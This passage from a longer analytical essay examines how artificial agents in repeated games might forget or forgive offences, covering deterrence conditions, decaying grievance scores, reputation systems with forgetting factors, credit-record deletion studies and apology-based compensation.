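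The study also bears on whether an agent should forget an offence or keep it and forgive. Palmer and colleagues first used leniency to decide which experiences the agent stored. The results were poor, and they suspect that unfiltered experiences from the early, random phase had biased the agents. They then stored each experience with its level of leniency and applied the leniency when the agent learned from it. This worked better, though the first method may have failed for reasons specific to the task.

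Lenient learning suits tasks in which all agents share a goal. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists cooperative navigation, coordination games and traffic signals among the successful uses of lenient learning. In a fully cooperative task, a teammate gains nothing by causing a bad outcome, so if it causes one, it was probably exploring or unlucky. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a partner can gain by defecting against an agent that ignores its losses.

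Overlooking bad outcomes can also encourage the learner to defect. Suppose its partner plays generous tit-for-tat and forgives one defection in ten. With the usual payoffs, a single defection gains the learner 2 points, but 90% of the time the partner retaliates in the next round and the learner loses 3. Defecting therefore loses 0.7 points on average. If a hysteretic learner scores the two rounds together, with the same α and β as before, its estimate settles at a gain of about 0.6 points. The learner gives too little weight to the retaliation that should deter it, so it keeps defecting.

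### What a forgiving decay rule would need

A decay rule meant to produce forgiveness would first need separate rates for offences and favours. *Caching for the Future* (2026) describes a system that could provide them, because it sets each memory's decay rate by type and can revise that rate later. For example, if B's failure to ship turned out to be a warehouse error, the system could make that record fade faster.

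The rule would also have to count an offence's age from the day it happened, as the simulation of travellers in Toulouse does for all its memories. Resetting a memory's age each time the agent recalls it makes sense for a delivery address, because frequent use suggests that the agent still needs it. But if an agent recalls an offence whenever it meets the offender, the frequent recall shows only that the two still meet.

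Finally, the rule shouldn't count justified retaliation as a new offence. Suppose A and B both use the lenient 90% rule, and offences lose 20% of their weight each week while favours lose 10%. B fails to ship in week 20, after nineteen good weeks. In week 21 the failure makes up 10.2% of B's record, so A withholds its payment. By week 22 the failure's share has fallen to 8.2%, so A is ready to pay again.

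If B counts the missed payment as an offence, that offence makes up 10.1% of A's record. B then holds back the parts in week 22, and the feud never ends. If B doesn't count it, both cooperate in week 22 and the pair recovers in two weeks. Making offences fade faster wasn't enough without this third condition.

To apply it, the program has to recognise retaliation, which becomes harder as the record of the original offence fades. If B loses the record of its own failure before the record of A's response, the response looks unprovoked to B. The program should therefore label a move as retaliation when storing it, while the reason is still on record.

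## How fast can an agent forget before others exploit it?

If the stakes are ordinary and the partner expects many more deals, an agent can forget a defection after two rounds and still make defecting unprofitable. It needs a longer memory when the relationship may end soon or when one deal is worth far more than the rest, and for some deals even a permanent memory would not make defecting unprofitable.

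### How many rounds of punishment are enough?

Suppose A cooperates until B defects, then stops cooperating for k rounds, forgets the offence and cooperates again. B can do no better than defect during those k rounds, and A doesn't count these defections as new offences.

By defecting, B gains T − R at once and loses R − P in each round of punishment. But the game may end before the punishment does. The round t steps ahead takes place with probability δ^t, where δ is the continuation probability, so B has no reason to defect if

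δ + δ² + … + δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

This is the deterrence condition. With the usual payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/2, or 1. At δ = 0.9, one round of punishment gives 0.9, slightly too little, and two rounds give 1.71. At δ = 0.6, two rounds give 0.96 and three give 1.18, so A needs three. At δ = 0.5, the sum approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no finite punishment is enough.

If the condition holds, B gains nothing by knowing when A will forget. If k = 2 and B defects every time A trusts it, B earns 5, 1 and 1, or 7 points in three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating. With k = 1, B would earn 5 and 1, the same 6 points as two rounds of cooperation, but it would get 5 of them in the first round, before the game could end.

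The condition protects A only against a partner that chooses whatever earns it the most points. If B keeps defecting regardless, A earns 2 points every three rounds instead of the 3 it would have earned by never trusting B again.

### One unusually large deal

Deals between firms vary in size, and B can choose when to defect. Suppose A pays in advance for a much larger order one week, and later orders return to their normal size. If B would gain 10 points by not shipping, five times the usual temptation, the sum has to reach 5, and if it would gain 20, the sum has to reach 10. The table shows how many rounds of punishment A needs.

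| Chance of another round | Usual temptation | Five times as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | permanent | not possible | not possible |
| 0.6 | 3 | not possible | not possible |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8 | not possible |
| 0.99 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

At δ = 0.9, even permanent punishment only adds up to 9, so A can't deter B from cheating on the largest order. A would have to split the order into smaller ones or ask for a deposit.

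δ is B's own estimate of the chance that the two will interact again. If B knows it is about to shut down, its δ is zero, and A's memory makes no difference to B's choice, even if A remembers everything.

### What does a longer memory cost?

A could play safe and hold every offence against B for a long time. Noise makes this expensive. Suppose both agents stop cooperating for k rounds after any defection, whichever of them made it. With a noise level of ε, an accident happens about once in 1/(2ε) rounds of cooperation, so the share of time they spend punishing is about

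2εk/(1 + 2εk)

The table uses a noise level of 1%.

| Rounds of punishment | Time spent punishing | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 29% | 2.4 |
| 80 | 62% | 1.8 |

With 80 rounds of punishment, the pair earns less than two agents that choose moves by coin toss. Noise also weakens the threat a little, because after an accident the pair would have defected on each other in some of those rounds anyway.

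A can avoid most of this loss by punishing offences on larger orders for longer. If it punishes B for two rounds after an ordinary offence and for eight after an offence on a fivefold order, it is as well protected at δ = 0.9 as if it punished every offence for eight rounds, and it loses much less to routine accidents. An agent with a complete log can do the same by ignoring the entry after k rounds.

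Liu and colleagues told their agents that δ was 0.99. At that value, two rounds of punishment satisfy the condition in both their Prisoner's Dilemma and their Trust Game, so deterrence alone does not require an agent to see 80 rounds. But the condition assumes that the agent punishes for two rounds. A language model with a short window may keep cooperating instead, which could explain why GPT-OSS-20B earned less with a short window than with a longer one.

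### A score that fades

An agent that uses a decaying score can punish repeat offenders for longer without a separate rule for them, whereas a fixed punishment is the same for the tenth offence as for the first. Suppose A keeps a grievance score for B that starts at zero and rises by 1 each time B defects while A is cooperating. The score loses 10% of its value every round, and A withholds cooperation while it is above 0.5.

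After a first offence the score falls from 1 to 0.53 in six rounds and to 0.48 in the seventh, when A cooperates again. If B defects in that round, the new offence adds 1 to the remaining 0.48, and the score of 1.48 takes longer to fall below 0.5.

| Offence | Score straight afterwards | Rounds of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 6 |
| Second, as soon as trust returns | 1.48 | 10 |
| Third, as soon as trust returns again | 1.46 | 10 |
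| Second, after 10 cooperative rounds | 1.17 | 8 |
| Second, after 30 cooperative rounds | 1.02 | 6 |

With a six-round window, A would punish each of these offences for six rounds. By the time A trusts B again, the old offence has left the window, so it adds nothing to the next one.

The escalation stops at ten rounds because trust returns only when the score is below 0.5, so a single new offence can never raise the score above 1.5. A designer who wants to punish a third offence more heavily than a second would need slower decay for repeat offenders, or a separate count of offences.

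At δ = 0.9, six rounds of punishment deter a temptation up to 4.2 times the usual one, and ten rounds deter one up to 5.9 times. An order five times the usual size is therefore safer with a partner that has just been punished than with one that has a clean record, because a repeat offence brings the longer punishment. Honest partners can also get the longer punishment by accident. At 1% noise, an honest partner that has slipped once has about a one in five chance of slipping again within the next 23 rounds, while enough of its old score remains to lengthen the punishment.

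### Ratings that forget

So far A has relied on its own dealings with B. Many markets pool records of such dealings into a rating, and whoever designs the rating has to decide how long an old complaint should count.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, add up the positive feedback r and the negative feedback s that a seller has received. The expected share of good deals is then (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), the formula that Görkem and Bingol's cooperators use. For display, the system turns this into a rating from −1 to 1, with newcomers at 0:

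rating = (r − s)/(r + s + 2)

Sellers can change, so the system also has a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Whenever new feedback arrives, the program multiplies the old totals by λ before adding the new feedback, so it needs to store only two numbers per seller. At λ = 1 old feedback never fades, and at λ = 0 only the latest feedback counts.

One of Jøsang and Ismail's examples is a seller that gets 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. If no ratings fade, the seller ends with a neutral score of 0. At λ = 0.9, their formulas give a score that turns negative after the seventh bad deal and ends at −0.72. Fading also keeps even a seller that has always been honest from scoring above 0.83 at λ = 0.9, or above 1/3 at λ = 0, because too little evidence of its good deals is retained to justify a higher score.

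When old ratings fade quickly, a cheat is detected sooner but also recovers its reputation sooner. A seller whose 25 ratings are all bad needs 26 honest deals to reach a positive overall rating if nothing fades, but only 7 if λ = 0.9.

### On-off attacks

A seller can exploit this with an on-off attack, alternating between good and bad conduct. Suppose buyers deal with a seller as long as its predicted share of good deals is at least 70%. After 100 honest deals, it would take 43 cheats in a row to bring the seller below 70% if the system counted every deal equally, but only three with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

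But if the seller spaces out its cheating, at λ = 0.9 it can cheat in one deal out of five forever without falling below 70%. A complete count would do even worse over the long run, since it would allow cheating in three deals out of ten.

*A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006) studied such attacks in wireless networks whose devices pass on each other's data. It proposed forgetting good conduct faster than bad. In the example, if good deals still fade by 10% each time but bad deals fade by only 2%, the seller can cheat at most once in 19 deals. An honest seller with 1% noise has little to fear, because a single slip leaves its expected share at about 80%. In simulations, the paper's trust system as a whole improved the flow of data and detected malicious devices effectively.

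A forgiving agent needs the reverse of this remedy. The decay rule that let A and B recover from a failed shipment made offences fade at 20% a week and favours at 10%. If A's rates were 2% for offences and 10% for favours, it would take seven weeks to trust B again under the lenient 90% rule, even if B shipped every week, compared with three weeks when both rates were 10%.

Which setting is better depends on the agent's partners. Letting offences fade faster works better when partners mostly fail by accident, while letting them fade more slowly works better in a market where some sellers cheat on purpose. The designer has to guess which partners the agent will meet, and attackers will look for agents whose designers guessed wrong.

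### Waiting for the record to clear

An on-off attack doesn't require a badly chosen setting. *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, 2014) analyses a long-lived player that meets a series of short-lived partners, each of whom sees only its most recent moves. The player behaves well until its record looks clean, exploits the resulting trust, and then starts again.

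A plays B every week, so it can punish B itself. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, each partner plays only once, so it gains nothing by punishing and reads the record only to guess what the player will do next. Their result therefore applies better to a marketplace of strangers than to two agents with a long relationship.

Another way to protect strangers is to keep a permanent but simple record. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, gave each member of a large population a count of its defections. Two members cooperate as long as both their counts are below a limit K. A limit above 1 lets members make a few mistakes without losing everyone's trust, even though defections are never erased.

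The count shows how often a member has defected but not against whom, so punishing a cheat raises it as much as cheating an honest partner does. The rule therefore works only if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. With the usual payoffs it gains less, 1 point instead of 2. A player willing to damage its record for 1 point would do so more readily for 2, so simple counts can't reliably sustain cooperation in the standard game. A record that marked justified retaliation could avoid the problem, but someone would have to judge what was justified.

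### Offenders with new names

An offender that changes its name doesn't have to wait for others to forget. Jøsang and Ismail warn that the change erases its feedback. On their scale a newcomer starts at 0, so any seller with a negative rating would gain by registering again. They assume that some form of authentication prevents this.

Without authentication, a community can make newcomers earn its trust. If everyone withholds cooperation from a new name for n rounds, an offender can face k rounds of punishment under its old name or n rounds under a new one. It will choose whichever is shorter, so punishing for longer than n rounds adds no deterrence. At δ = 0.9, newcomers would have to wait two rounds to deter ordinary cheating and eight to deter cheating on an order five times as large. Honest newcomers would have to wait just as long. How an agent treats strangers therefore limits how much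 cheating it can deter by remembering offenders.

An agent can also profit by building a good reputation and then cheating. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by praising each other and by making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. The men's clean record on small deals was weak evidence of what they would do with a large one, which is the problem in the right-hand column of the deterrence table. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving feedback more weight when the deal is more valuable, so that a run of trivial sales adds little to a seller's reputation.

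### What happened when credit files forgot

Credit records provide field evidence on erasure. In the United States, credit bureaus must stop reporting a personal bankruptcy after ten years and most other bad debts after seven. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed about 44,000 people with a bankruptcy on file and 20,000 without one between 1994 and 1997. The law sets the deletion date regardless of how a person is doing, so a sudden change in the tenth year is probably an effect of the deletion.

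Among former bankrupts with credit scores between the 40th and 50th percentiles, the deletion moved the average person past another 19% of the population. In the best-scoring group, credit card limits rose by about $1,800. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, presumably because the rest of their files still looked bad. In a second dataset with monthly records, the new cards began to appear about six months after the deletion.

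In what Musto calls "market efficiency in reverse", the improvement in scores was gone within a year, and by 18 months scores were lower than predicted from the original ones, which had taken the bankruptcy into account. Total debt was about $8,200 higher than predicted, and people were more often at least 30 days late with a payment.

The evidence for the month-by-month timing is weak because it comes from only 96 people, and the rise in late payments among them wasn't statistically significant. Musto's comparison group was people who had never gone bankrupt, so the extra late payments could mean that easier credit led former bankrupts into trouble, as he thinks, or that they had been riskier than their scores suggested all along. Either way, a ten-year-old default seems to have been useful information for lenders.

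*Bad Credit, No Problem?* studied the same kind of deletion and again found a large increase in credit limits and more borrowing, but no change in employment or earnings. The deleted bankruptcies were still associated with bad outcomes in the credit market, but they didn't predict how people did at work. Whether an old record is worth keeping can therefore depend on who will use it, since an agent that once paid late may still be a poor credit risk but a good supplier.

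The results for jobs were different in Sweden. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information*, Bos and Liberman used a policy change that removed past defaults from public view earlier for some people than for others. People whose defaults were removed earlier were more likely to have a job and had higher incomes. The results may differ because employers in the two countries rely on credit records to different degrees. Bos and Liberman add that the risk of losing work may be one reason borrowers repay. If so, earlier removal would also weaken deterrence.

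Deleting records can also affect people who never had one. In 2017, American credit bureaus deleted public records other than bankruptcies. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, card limits and card debt both rose by 6% for people who lost a record. Among people who never had such a record, credit shifted from groups in which the records had been common to groups in which they had been rare. Lenders that can no longer see who defaulted apparently judge people more by whom they resemble. If a marketplace erased its agents' records, honest agents that resembled typical cheats could lose business in the same way.

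These studies mostly measure what happens after the deletion. They provide much less evidence on whether people default more readily because they know the record will disappear, which is the question the deterrence condition answers in theory. Musto points out that the prospect of a clean file may make bankruptcy more attractive, but it may also encourage people who have already gone bankrupt to use credit carefully until the record is deleted.

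### When is it worth forgetting a default?

Elul and Gottardi (2015), in *Bankruptcy*, argue for erasing records of default, using a model in which entrepreneurs repeatedly borrow to fund risky projects. Some entrepreneurs are riskier than others, and lenders can't see how much effort any of them makes. As Elul and Gottardi explain in an earlier version of the paper, forgetting defaults weakens incentives beforehand because it reduces the punishment for failure. But once a default has happened, forgetting generally helps, because an entrepreneur whose file looks like everyone else's once again has a reputation to protect, and so a reason to work hard.

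Elul and Gottardi find that the gain from some forgetting outweighs the loss if borrowers are patient enough and low effort isn't too wasteful. Patient borrowers are much like partners with a high δ in the deterrence condition, which need less punishment because they care about the future.

Their model also implies that no lender would choose to forget, because each does better by using all the information it can get, so a regulator has to impose forgetting. In Turker and Bingol's simulation, agents had an incentive to forget, but being exploited was no worse for them than refusing to play, whereas a lender can lose the whole loan.

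The law covers only what credit bureaus report. As Musto notes, a lender may still act on an old bankruptcy that it recorded itself. Similarly, a marketplace for artificial agents could delete a complaint from its shared ratings, but it couldn't easily remove it from the verbatim logs that individual agents keep.

The model doesn't determine how long records should last. A summary by the American Economic Association calls the best reporting period an open question and mentions Swedish research suggesting that a couple of years might be enough.

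A and B also face the conflict between deterring an offence and repairing the damage afterwards. A's threat of a two-round punishment deters B from defecting, but once B has defected, both would earn more by skipping the punishment and cooperating immediately. The threat therefore won't deter B if B expects A to relent.

*Cooperation in Games with Forgetfulness* (Thomadsen and Bhardwaj, 2011) models players who forget, as companies and managers do, whereas standard game theory assumes that players never forget. In the model, forgetfulness can make cooperation harder because players lose the ability to punish. Under some conditions, however, it makes severe punishments credible, including ones that push a player below its minimax payoff, the payoff that a player with perfect recall can guarantee itself. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma this payoff is 1, since a player can always defect.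 A forgetful player can presumably end up with less because it no longer knows enough about the state of the game to choose its best reply.

### Paying instead of waiting

An agent whose record of offenses fades at a fixed rate forgives every offender after the same delay, whether the offender made a mistake or cheated. An offender that compensates the victim gives it a reason to forgive immediately.

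*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) simulated a population of 100 players. Before a repeated game, two players could agree to cooperate in every round, and whoever broke the agreement had to compensate the other. Players sometimes defected by mistake. When the only choices were to keep the agreement or end it, the most successful players proposed agreements, honoured them and, once an agreement had failed, took revenge by defecting for the rest of the game.

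The researchers then let an offender save the agreement by paying the victim a smaller sum as an apology. Apologies worked best when they cost more than cooperating but less than the compensation for breaking the agreement. In that range, they raised cooperation substantially when about 10% of moves were mistakes. If an apology cost less than cooperating, players appeared who always defected and always apologised, since they saved more by defecting than they paid, and cooperation fell below the level without apologies. If an apology cost far too much, revenge became the better strategy again.

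The same reasoning shows how large an apology between A and B must be. With the usual payoffs, B gains 2 points by defecting and A loses 3. B has to give up more than 2 points when it apologises, or it could profit by defecting and apologising every week. If B transferred 3 points to A, A would be no worse off than if B had shipped. If both agents always make this transfer after an accident, they average about 2.99 points a round at 1% noise. That is more than they average with a two-round punishment, because they lose only the round in which the accident happened.

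Without a deposit or outside enforcement, B will pay only if it would lose more by refusing. Refusing leads to k rounds of punishment, and B loses R − P in each. At δ = 0.9, B loses about 3.4 points from a two-round punishment, so it would rather pay 3. In general, a payment can be both large enough to deter B and small enough for B to accept only if the deterrence condition holds.

So apologies don't let A forget an offence any sooner if B hasn't made amends for it. But A loses much less by having a long memory, since it can threaten 80 rounds of punishment and almost never carry them out against a partner that makes amends for its accidents. A would stop acting on a logged offence once B made amends, however recent the offence was, and would keep acting on it if B never did.

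Language-model agents can easily write a good apology that costs the sender nothing. In Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' model, accepting such apologies amounts to forgiving without an apology, which helps only when cooperation is valuable enough. A would therefore need to see a refund, a replacement shipment or a forfeited deposit before it cleared the entry.
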